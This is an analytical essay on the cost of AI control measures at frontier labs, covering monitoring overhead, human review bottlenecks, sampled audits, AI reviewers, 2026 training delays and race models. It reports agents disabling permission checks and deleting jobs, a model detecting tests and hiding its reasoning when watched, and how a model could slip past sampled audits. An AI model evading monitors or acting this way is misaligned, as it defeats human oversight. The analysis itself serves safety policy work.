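Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That would have taken about ten person-years at one hour of staff time per issue, or less than two at ten minutes per issue with AI doing most of the work. Amodei said the number was typical of what AI is now finding across the industry, so it doesn't suggest that Anthropic was unusually careless. After the company clears the backlog, the ongoing work should take less staff time, although new code will bring new flaws.

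### Low and high estimates

In November 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated that proposed American safety rules would add 1 to 2% to the cost of training a model. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he puts the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models, at $5 million and $15 million. He allows $25 million for a large company to do similar work, which is at most 0.1% of the cost of a training run of at least $25 billion.

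People at AI companies told Alexander that the cost would mostly be complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a total of 1%. He adds perhaps another 1% for future rules on outside audits and on verifying the location of chips.

Alexander treats America's tenfold advantage in compute as worth one to two years, so a rule that adds 2% to the cost of training would shorten its lead over China by three to six days. He also considers that he may be off by a factor of ten, and that there may be ten such rules. At the same rate, a single rule that adds 10% would shorten the lead by two to four weeks. Ten of them would double the cost of training and shorten the lead by about four to seven months, which is most or all of a typical lead over China.

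But even the higher figures don't include the cost of controlling internal agents. The laws he considers would make companies publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test models for catastrophic abilities and report the results. These costs are roughly fixed for each company or model, so they look small next to a huge training run. The cost of monitoring grows with the amount of work that agents do, much of it after training ends. Restricted clusters and blocking checks also slow work down, and the delay can matter a lot even if the financial cost is trivial.

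Alexander's comparison is also with China, which has far less compute. But a company that adopts safeguards on its own has to worry first about American rivals, which may have about as much compute as it does.

If the full cost of testing is ten times its direct cost, as people inside the companies advised Alexander, then compute may also be a small part of the cost of monitoring. At the same multiple, a compute bill of 1% would mean a total overhead of 10%. Nobody has shown that this multiple applies to monitoring, but the advice is a good reason not to treat the compute bill as the whole overhead.

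In the illustrative figures above, monitoring with sampling and a fast two-stage check uses about 1% of a company's compute and slows its agents by 3.5%. A developer that checked every action for 10 seconds, with a monitor that uses as much compute as the agent, would slow its agents by 35% and double their compute. If all its research slowed by that much, the developer would lose a three-month lead in less than nine months' worth of work. Either developer would also face friction from restricted access, which is probably the largest unknown.

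Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. This is a much larger cost than Alexander's 1 to 2%, but it includes product and release decisions, so it isn't an estimate of control overhead.

### The safety tax as models improve

The idea of a safety tax helps in thinking about whether these percentages will last. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) credits the term to Paul Christiano, who used it in 2019 for the cost of alignment, but it extends easily to control.

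Jensen and colleagues model the trade-off with two equations:

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α × performance^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the developer is at safety and performance work, while α and β measure how much each improves with more compute. The important number is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If θ is zero or negative, there is little or no safety tax. This could happen with self-driving cars, because customers are unlikely to buy a car that performs well but isn't safe.

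Suppose α and β are both 0.5. Doubling performance then takes four times as much performance compute. If θ is 1, keeping the same level of safety also takes four times as much safety compute, so the percentage overhead doesn't change. If θ is 1.5, it takes eight times as much, and an overhead of 5% becomes 10%. The authors assume that safety follows this kind of curve, but note far less research on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does. There is no good estimate of θ for AI control.

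Monitoring shows how θ could turn out to be high. Cheaper computing lowers the cost of the agents as well as the monitor, so it doesn't reduce the overhead by itself. The overhead stays low when the monitor costs much less than the agent, as when Opus 4.6 monitors Mythos Preview. By August, Anthropic had upgraded one of its two monitors to Opus 4.8. If agents eventually do work that cheaper models can't follow, the developer will need a monitor about as strong as the agent, and the ratio of the monitor's price to the agent's will rise toward one.

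Better tools should lower other costs. Anthropic is using Claude to help replace outside software with its own more secure versions, which would have been very expensive when people had to write all the code. Automated audits have also made it practical to review huge amounts of past activity. Anthropic's biological safety filters were off for contractors for eleven months, during which the contractors had 133 million exchanges with its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company later had a model review the transcripts it had kept. At a minute per exchange, people would have needed more than 1,200 working years to read all 133 million.

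### Safeguards that also catch mistakes

Some safeguards make up for part of the compute and time they use by catching ordinary errors, which agents make often. Anthropic has a Claude model review proposed code changes for bugs, security flaws and differences between what a change is supposed to do and what it does. A well-run software company would want this review even if it weren't worried about misaligned AI. Automated tests that check whether new code has broken a security rule are useful for the same reason.

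One incident shows the harm a missing check can allow. According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, outside the company's automated monitoring. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Controls that now exist would very likely have blocked the agents from bypassing the permission checks.

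A blocking check that slows work by 3.5% makes up the lost time if it prevents about one task in 29 from being wasted. That seems plausible for agents that sometimes delete other people's work, but less so for very reliable ones. So as models improve, catching honest mistakes may save less time while the potential damage from a misaligned model grows.

A monitor designed for catastrophic risks may also fail to produce some of these savings. In two earlier incidents, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of cluster jobs. Anthropic's monitoring flagged the actions but didn't alert researchers, probably because the later filter was focused on more dangerous behavior.

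IFP argues that reducing risks may be necessary for rapid AI progress to continue, which would give developers a broader reason to fund safeguards. But it warns that competition may push companies to invest in capabilities instead of better monitoring and control. A company under that pressure will find it easiest to keep the safeguards that save its engineers time every week. Safeguards that matter only if a model is misaligned will be harder to justify, because they have no visible benefit in an ordinary week.

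## When does human review become the bottleneck?

Agents get faster with each new model, but people still read at about the same speed. A developer could therefore leave its human review rules unchanged and still lose a larger share of its speed to review each year.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that the processors can share. The rest takes as long as before, which limits how much faster the whole program can run. The same reasoning applies to a company whose agents speed up only part of its research.

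Take a project that used to take people one year. A fraction f of that time stays with people, who work at their old speed. AI does the remaining 1 − f of the work s times faster. (Here s is a speed, not the slowdown in the break-even formula.) People need f years and the AI needs (1 − f)/s years, so

speed-up = 1/(f + (1 − f)/s).

Suppose a project would take people one year without AI, and they keep 10% of the work, all of it review. The review takes about five weeks, however fast the AI is. If AI is 10 times as fast as people, the project takes 0.10 + 0.09 = 0.19 years, a speed-up of 5.3. Without review, the speed-up would be 10, so review reduces it by 47%. If AI is 100 times as fast, the speed-up is 9.2 instead of 100, a reduction of 91%.

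| Share of original work left with people | Speed-up with AI 10 times as fast | With AI 100 times as fast | Limit with infinitely fast AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Review increases the time the work takes by a fraction f(s − 1), where f is the share of the original work left to people and s is how many times faster AI does the rest. A leader that is three months ahead, with six months of work left at full speed, loses its whole lead if review makes that work take 50% longer. If its rival has equally fast AI and reviews nothing, the leader can leave at most 5.6% of the original work to people when s is 10, and 0.5% when s is 100. For a task that used to take a 40-hour week, that is a little over two hours of review in the first case and 12 minutes in the second.

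These figures assume that people only do review. At present they also direct the research by choosing what to work on, and thezvi reports that many observers see this "research taste" as the main limit on how fast AI can speed up research. A rival without safeguards also needs people to direct its research, so that work isn't control overhead. Suppose directing the research takes 10% of the original work, and review for AI control takes another 2%. The review then makes the project 9.5% longer when s is 10, and 18% longer when s is 100. If AI could also direct the research, the same review would make the project 18% longer when s is 10, and 198% longer when s is 100.

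Human review slows work down fairly little while AI still needs people for other reasons, but it becomes the main bottleneck once AI can do the rest of the work without them. By then the models will be more capable, so an unreviewed mistake could do the company more damage.

The law is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that people and AI take turns. Review causes less delay if agents can start the next piece of work while people check the last one, or if the company can divide the checking among more people. But the law also assumes that the amount of review is fixed, whereas faster agents produce more work to check.

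### What the companies' figures measure

No leading developer publishes its f. The closest public figures are for code changes, contributions to code or benchmark points, and none can be used directly in the formula.

Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon has the most direct figures on human involvement. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), AI writes more than 75% of the lab's production code. But agents handled only 11.9% of code changes entirely by themselves in September, up from 7.5% in April. The rest needed a person's edits, and people checked every change before release.

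The 88% is a share of changes, not of time, so using 0.88 as f would wrongly imply that AI could never speed up the work by more than 14%. If people spend a tenth as long on each of those changes as they would have spent writing it, their edits take about 9% of the original time, plus whatever the final check takes. The trend is also hard to interpret. The share of fully delegated changes would take more than eight years to reach 100% if it kept gaining 4.4 percentage points every five months, but about two years if it kept growing by the same factor.

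Some work already needs much less human work. Google finished one complex code migration six times faster than it could have a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. By Amdahl's law, the parts that did not speed up can have made up at most a sixth of the earlier working time.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of research as a whole. The evidence included a survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists and an internal index of 92 tests. The index has risen 30% faster since April than before, but the difference isn't statistically significant, so the data are compatible with no acceleration or with a fair amount. In late November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited AI self-improvement with the recent leap in the company's models' capabilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief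 says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Kavukcuoglu was also promoting those models, and may have had others besides Argon in mind.

Anthropic's figures are more dramatic. Its October filing says Claude made over 90% of contributions to the company's code in September, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). The average amount of code contributed per engineer each day was more than 45 times the 2024 level. The filing doesn't define a contribution, which could be a single line or a whole set of changes, and it doesn't give the share of AI-written code that goes into use without human corrections. The figures come from internal records and also serve as advertising for the coding agent that Anthropic sells. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has called his company's share of AI-written code "meaningless" because AI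 now influences all of the company's code, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*.

Output also grows much faster than progress. A METR survey report (2026) distinguishes gains in speed from gains in value, because people with fast AI take on extra tasks that weren't worth doing before. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, tried to infer from Anthropic's code output how much AI speeds up its researchers, but colleagues at METR disagreed with his conclusions. A reader of his analysis pointed out that if coding used to take half of everyone's time, and each result needs a fixed amount of code, then even infinitely fast coding can only double the code produced. A 45-fold increase therefore suggests that engineers now write far more code per result, or that AI has also sped up the rest of their work.

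The best public evidence on total speed is METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, but would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed very roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The speed estimate relies on tasks with easily checked answers, so it may exaggerate the gain in real research. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would exaggerate the recent acceleration.

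Combining this with the twelvefold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much of the work is review. If AI made part of the work 12 times as fast but the whole only twice as fast, about 45% of the original work didn't speed up at all. If the real gain on the accelerated part was threefold, that share falls to 25%. METR considered the staff polls very weak evidence. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticized a staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. The part that didn't speed up also includes waiting for experiments to run, so review could be a small fraction of it.

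METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, although it wasn't confident about this. It didn't list human review. But Anthropic's redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, according to thezvi. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that the redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates, and that METR's team partly disagreed about the findings. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, ETV Bharat reported.

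Outsiders therefore can't tell how much human review was already slowing Anthropic down in October. METR did learn that AI was speeding up the research mainly by assisting people and made few fully autonomous contributions. That suggests the company still needed its people for much more than review.

### Review under heavy volume

An engineer who spent four hours a week reviewing colleagues' code in 2024 would need 180 hours a week to review 45 times as much at the same pace, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. Anthropic's engineers must be reading faster, reading a smaller share of the code, or leaving more of the checking to software.

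Agent activity has grown even faster than the code. The value of Anthropic's internal Claude use, at the prices it charges customers, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. If the amount of work grew in proportion, a team that could read all of it in January could read less than 0.4% of it by September. Anthropic has also replaced GitHub, where many developers store and review code, with an internal system better suited to the scale of its work, according to thezvi's *AI #190*.

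Both reading speed and dependencies between changes can limit how fast people review code. A team at Google Cloud found that its bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. One set of changes to an agent was too large for any single reviewer to grasp. When the team tried to split it up, the pieces depended on one another, so a delay in approving one held up the others. More reviewers would have helped with the reading but not much with the dependencies.

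A larger survey of software developers by Google Cloud (2025) found that AI speeds up development but exposes weaknesses later in the process. Teams with good feedback and loosely connected systems benefited, while those without strong automated tests and fast feedback found that more changes made their software less stable. Pichai's more recent figures are consistent with this, as Google now undoes a third fewer code changes. This is good evidence that a well-equipped company can produce more code with fewer visible faults, but people undo a change only after noticing a fault, so the count wouldn't include a flaw that a model had deliberately hidden.

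Automated tests can miss problems that a person would catch. When METR (2025) gave an agent a small set of real software tasks, the agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed manual review. Models have improved enormously since then, so the result is weak evidence about today's failure rate, but it shows why a developer can't assume that code is fine because it passes the tests.

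People also become less attentive when they have to approve too many things, a problem known as approval fatigue. Many Claude Code users turned off its approval requests, and Anthropic reported, in describing how it built an automated replacement, that users approved 93% of them. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But someone who approved everything without reading would have made the same decision as these users 93% of the time, which gives people little reason to keep reading.

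Careful approval may also take more time than reviewers have. If an agent asks permission 1,000 times a day and each request takes 30 seconds to read, a reviewer needs more than eight hours to answer them all. A reviewer who spends five seconds on each finishes in less than an hour and a half, and the company can still truthfully say that a person approved every action. Professional reviewers inside an AI company should be more careful than ordinary users, but they may have deadlines, as drug reviewers do.

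### Auditing a sample

The protection that a sampled audit gives depends on how much of the work auditors examine and how well they examine it. Let q be the sampling rate, the chance that an auditor examines any given piece of work. Let d be the detection rate, the chance that the auditor recognizes a harmful act after examining it. The auditor then catches any one harmful act with probability qd and misses it with probability 1 − qd. If a model commits k harmful acts and the chances are independent, the probability of catching at least one is

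1 − (1 − qd)^k.

Suppose auditors examine 10% of the work and recognize half of the harmful acts they see, so qd is 5%.

| Number of harmful acts | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

If reviewing everything would take 10% of the original work, auditing a tenth of it would take 1%. With AI 100 times as fast as people, the audit raises the total speed-up from 9.2 to 50 times. Sampling may not miss many more harmful acts than full review, because tired reviewers who read everything and recognize only 5% of harmful acts catch no more than these auditors do.

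On average, the auditors first catch the model on its 20th harmful act, so they miss the first 19. This is acceptable if each act does only a little damage, such as slightly weakening an experiment, and if the company responds to the first catch by investigating the model and reviewing its earlier work. Sampling works well against a model that has to misbehave many times to achieve anything.

If one act is enough to cause a catastrophe, the same audit has a 5% chance of detecting it. Examining all the work would take ten times the effort and raise this only to 50%, and any further improvement would require a better detection rate. Even a successful audit may come too late, so an irreversible action needs a review that has a high detection rate and is completed before the action can proceed. The most extreme case is reviewing a plan for a single decisive action.

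The formula also works for automated monitors, such as the Anthropic monitor that covered 0.2% of some internal traffic and caught 93% of forbidden side tasks in tests. If each check covered a single act and the monitor caught the same share in practice, a model would have to misbehave about 370 times before the monitor had a 50% chance of catching it at least once. If the monitor covered 25% of traffic, the share Anthropic sampled elsewhere, the model would have to misbehave only three times.

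The assumption of independence matters a lot. Auditors might recognize half of all harmful acts because they always spot one kind of flaw and never spot another. They would then never catch a model that produced only the second kind. If a model sticks to one kind and is equally likely to choose either, the probability of catching it over 100 acts is about 50% instead of 99.4%. A company that has measured only the average detection rate wouldn't know whether its auditors' misses were independent or concentrated in one kind of flaw.

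### Letting AI do the checking

An AI reviewer can read everything the agents write as fast as they write it, so people would need to look only at what it flags. If this worked well enough, f could fall toward zero, and Amdahl's law would no longer be much of a constraint.

A monitor that flags 1% of agents' work for human review cuts the amount people have to read a hundredfold. But if agents come to produce a hundred times as much work, people will have as much to read as they did at the start. The monitor then has to raise fewer false alarms, or people have to also let AI make some of the decisions about flagged work.

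The larger objection to using a model as the reviewer is that the developer has to trust it. METR (2026) tested this kind of oversight by giving agents software tasks while another model monitored them for signs that they were also pursuing a different task. The monitor's accuracy depended on how capable it was relative to the agent. A developer with an unusually capable new model must therefore choose between an older monitor, which is easier to trust but may not understand the work, and a second copy of the new model, which understands the work but may share any unintended goals.

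People can reduce this problem by checking the AI reviewer instead of rereading all the work. They can give it examples with known flaws, measure how many it finds, and audit a sample of the work it has approved. This takes far less time than reading everything, and sampling is a good way to catch a careless reviewer because it repeats its mistakes. But a reviewer that does well on test examples might still deliberately let through one important act, and the sample would probably miss it. AI reviewers are therefore easier to justify for finding ordinary errors than for checking the rare decisions where a developer most needs an independent review.

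In its amended filing, Anthropic wrote that it did not foresee being able to use Claude safely to design and build successive frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding, according to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026). The company was considering changes to its safety policy to keep humans in charge. It also warned that its data on the pace of progress arrive late, so it may recognize a sharp acceleration only after it has happened. AI progress could therefore become much faster before anyone adjusts the amount of review.

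The filing's phrase "meaningful human oversight" could mean very different amounts of work. Even if oversight took only 1% of the time people would need to do the work themselves, Anthropic would move at half the speed of an equally capable rival with no human review once AI was 100 times as fast as people.

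## What did the deliberate delays of 2026 cost the developers that chose them?

Review and monitoring slow a developer a little every day, but in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each stopped part of their work completely for a few weeks. Estimates of the time lost vary from two or three days to a large part of a several-month lead, mostly because the companies stopped different things.

### Holding back Mythos

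Anthropic kept its Mythos model off the general market from February to June 2026. In April it called the model too dangerous for the public, according to Tech Trenches, and an unauthorized group got access on the day of the announcement. Amodei's estimate, still the best available, is that the wait probably used up a significant part of a several-month lead.

Anthropic mostly lost sales, because its staff were already using Mythos Preview widely in April. If it was five months ahead in February and its rivals kept up their usual pace, a four-month wait left it one month as the only seller of a model that good. According to Dean Ball, a developer earns back much of a model's cost in its early months on sale.

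Anthropic's next quarter was weak, which fits this story but doesn't prove it. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, and considers this disappointing given how fast the company had been growing. The post attributes this to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals' in practical use. People disliked three successive versions of Opus, another of the company's models, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Releasing Mythos earlier might have won customers before Astra appeared, but it wouldn't have made people like Opus more.

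The developer probably lost less ground to Chinese competitors by waiting, because the wait also gave them four fewer months to learn from its model. ChinaTalk suggests that holding back releases might even widen the true gap between American and Chinese developers, and that the revenue American companies give up wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese ones. Other American companies with strong models of their own were more likely to benefit.

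### OpenAI's pause over Astra

Much less is public about OpenAI's delay. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking.

The exact dates of OpenAI's training pause are unclear. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* mentions that OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked Hugging Face in July, which may be the same pause. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. Halting a rollout delays only a product, so its cost differed from that of pausing the training run, even if the same concerns led to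 both.

OpenAI delayed for a few weeks without getting a clear answer on whether Astra was safe. About half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't establish whether the model was safe, and the company later released it anyway.

Rodriguez calls the pause expensive but doesn't give a figure. From the outside, there is little sign of lasting damage. Thezvi's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 by November 26, less than two months after halting version 6.1. But outsiders don't know when OpenAI had planned to release them, or how much better they would have been without the pause.

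### Anthropic's six weeks

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to slow their capability gains so that work on preventing risks could keep up. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer.

Anthropic first disclosed a delay of its own in late October, in the filing for its stock market listing. The company had put off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to strengthen its defenses against theft of the model's weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a November essay in which Amodei put the delay at six weeks or more, from November to January, and gave better alignment as another reason for it. He denied that any incident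 had prompted the delay and said the company would extend it if safety and security weren't good enough by January.

Anthropic also pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei calling the setbacks to internal and commercial launches "costly delays". Mathur reports that before using a major algorithmic advance in training, Anthropic now also assesses whether the advance is safe and whether the company could still monitor the resulting models. These assessments add work to each such advance.

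The 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capabilities research also recurs. Safety work with the model can start immediately, and Amodei presents the wait as an experiment that the company may lengthen.

### How six weeks can shrink to three days

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the six-week pretraining delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5 to 7% of the delay. Lifland (2026) reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and suspects that it is slightly too low.

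This is possible because pretraining is only one source of progress. While the big run is delayed, researchers can keep testing ideas on small models, and the company can improve its existing models through later stages of training. Researchers can also apply what they learn to the January run, so it should produce a somewhat better model than a November run would have. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledged in a footnote that smaller-scale research continues and makes up for some of the delay, though by no means all of it.

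For illustration, if pretraining provides a quarter of a company's progress, stopping it for 42 days puts the company 10.5 days behind. If the better January run then recovers three quarters of that loss, the company ends up 2.6 days behind. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the real shares, but neither has to be extreme for a six-week pause to cause a delay of only a few days.

The delay may set Anthropic back more than Lifland estimates. The estimate assumes that research continues while pretraining is delayed, but Anthropic is also moving technical staff out of that research. Pretraining may also matter more than it used to. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a remarkable acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining results over the past year or so. If Anthropic's results have improved in the same way, six weeks without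 a new run sets it back more than it would have a few years ago.

Amodei can still be right that the delay is "very substantial." If the next model comes out six weeks late, Anthropic loses six weeks of sales, and its products may look weaker than its rivals' in the meantime. Lifland measures when AI becomes dangerous, and a company can release one model six weeks late but reach that point only days late.

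The two measures give very different results in the break-even formula. For a leader three months ahead with 18 months of work left, losing three days lowers the break-even overhead only from 17% to 16%, while a complete six-week stop would lower it to 9%.

### Why a two-week wait can cost more

Lifland expects the 14-day wait to slow development more than the six-week delay if Anthropic keeps it up throughout takeoff, the period from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses top experts in every field. The wait would then postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

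Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. This is consistent with Lifland's figures but doesn't independently confirm them, because it comes from the same group's model. Lifland also cautions that the results for a longer wait, which Amodei wants the law to require, are medians of wide distributions. The figures for 14 days are unlikely to be much more certain.

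The wait costs less than 14 days per model because research carries on with the previous one. If the new model would make research g times as fast as the old one does, then

days lost per wait = 14 × (1 − 1/g).

A new model that speeds up research by 10% has g = 1.1, so each wait sets the developer back about 1.3 days. METR lists three internal models in four months. At that rate there would be about 13 models in 18 months, and 13 such waits would set the developer back 17 days. If each model sped up research by 20%, the total would be 30 days.

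The wait sets a developer back more as AI does more of the research. People still direct most of the work now, and a slightly older model is nearly as useful as the newest. Once models do the research mostly by themselves, going two weeks without the newest one could be a serious sacrifice. A company will then have much more reason to shorten the wait or to decide that a given model doesn't really advance the frontier.

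### The warning to investors

Anthropic warned in its filing that safety measures could slow its capability gains relative to competitors. This is compatible with the low estimates, because the warning doesn't specify the size of the slowdown, and a loss of three days would be consistent with it. A company going public has a strong legal reason to mention anything that might go wrong, and NDTV counts about 94 pages of risk factors in the filing. The warning shows that Anthropic considered a slowdown possible and worth disclosing.

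The filing is more informative about which delays Anthropic can accept. In thezvi's reading, the core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. Thezvi also concludes that Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that it won't slow the frontier by itself, apart from letting in outside evaluators. A month later Anthropic announced the delay and the wait, so it was willing to do somewhat more alone than this suggests. But it limited the wait, the measure that most directly restricts AI's role in improving AI, to 14 days.

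Anthropic's rivals kept releasing models. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Google says the last of them, Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. OpenAI's Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 came out in the same period. These releases weren't a cost of the pretraining delay, because a model that started pretraining in November wouldn't have been on sale by then. Anthropic also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Any commercial damage from the later start should appear in 2027, while damage from the pause on general releases could appear sooner.

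Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is very weak evidence of what investors thought the six-week delay would cost. Anyone who had read the filing already knew about the delay, and index funds had to buy the shares by the end of that day, as Tech Trenches points out.

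A delay can also bring benefits. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that rivals became more interested in the practice once candidates told them this was why. If he is right, a public delay helps with hiring and may lead competitors to slow down too. In a commentary on Amodei's essay, thezvi suspects that some candidates cite such practices because they want to fit in at Anthropic. Rodriguez, who like Amodei offers no numbers, argues that a company that holds back loses customers, investors and top researchers to whoever releases the better model.

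### Can anyone check the dates?

All these estimates assume that Anthropic would otherwise have started pretraining in November. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw the original date and won't see the run begin. Anthropic also decides itself when its security and alignment are good enough. The delay would have cost nothing if the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway, a possibility raised by a commenter on StanislavKrym's post.

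Tech Trenches itself gives the best reply. It accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Commenters on the post argue that a whistleblower would expose a fake pause, and that Anthropic would be throwing away its reputation for a very small gain. One also points out that the company is making other sacrifices, such as moving researchers to safety work. These are good reasons to believe that a delay happened, but much weaker evidence of its length, because an ambitious training schedule can slip for ordinary reasons and a company can honestly describe an optimistic date as the plan.

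The 14-day wait is even harder to check from outside. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and what counts as capabilities research rather than safety work. Tech Trenches notes that the essay doesn't mention anyone checking the 14 days or keeping a public log of which jobs used the new model.

Outside evaluators could help with both problems. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are supposed to have roughly the same access as employees. They could look at the training schedule and the records of computer use. But thezvi reports that AI companies haven't given evaluators all the access this arrangement promises, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

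### The price in lead time

By Lifland's estimate, a six-week delay in pretraining uses up 2 to 3% of a three-month lead (about 91 days) if rivals do nothing similar. The 14-day wait uses up about 15% of the lead by the time AI research is fully automated and about 31% by the time AI can do nearly all white-collar work. Stopping all progress for six weeks would use up 46%, but neither company did that.

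Delays change a developer's lead over a rival only if one company is delayed longer than the other. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post thinks OpenAI's safety problems slowed it this autumn by about as much as Anthropic plans to slow down. If so, neither company lost much ground to the other, although both may have lost some to Google.

The six-week delay therefore seems worthwhile for a developer worried about its lead. The developer gets six weeks to improve security before the new model's weights exist, and loses perhaps three days of its lead. But a delay that hardly affects the lead also hardly slows AI. According to Gould and Bostock, Amodei hoped that pacing could provide "even an extra year or two" before critical capabilities arrive, and three days is less than 1% of a year.

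The companies chose these delays themselves, and they had good reason to choose ones that would do them little harm. If its safeguards stopped working, a leader might have to stop the research that its lead depends on. The small loss from delaying one training run doesn't show that the loss from stopping that research would also be small.

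## Do models of races predict that safeguards shrink?

Short voluntary delays are a poor guide to what a developer would do if safety required a real sacrifice of its lead. Economists and AI researchers have studied that situation using game-theoretic models in which each developer weighs safety against speed. The predicted outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no developer can gain by changing only its own. Competition makes the race more dangerous in most of these models, but some also give conditions under which a purely selfish leader would hold back.

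### How the gap limits the leader's safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

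A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the follower by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then just under s − Δ, because that is the chance that its own AI works. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The follower therefore holds back as long as

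s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if the gap is at least e. The table gives the resulting chance that the leader's AI works.

| Gap over the follower | Hostility of 1 | Hostility of 0.5 | Hostility of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

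The gap is the leader's lead divided by the time complete safety would take, so if complete safety would take 12 months, a three-month lead is a gap of 0.25. At maximum hostility, the leader spends all three months on safety, reaches 25% of complete safety, and finishes at the same time as a follower that takes no precautions. This is the same limit as the break-even overhead, since the leader can spend no more time on safety than its lead.

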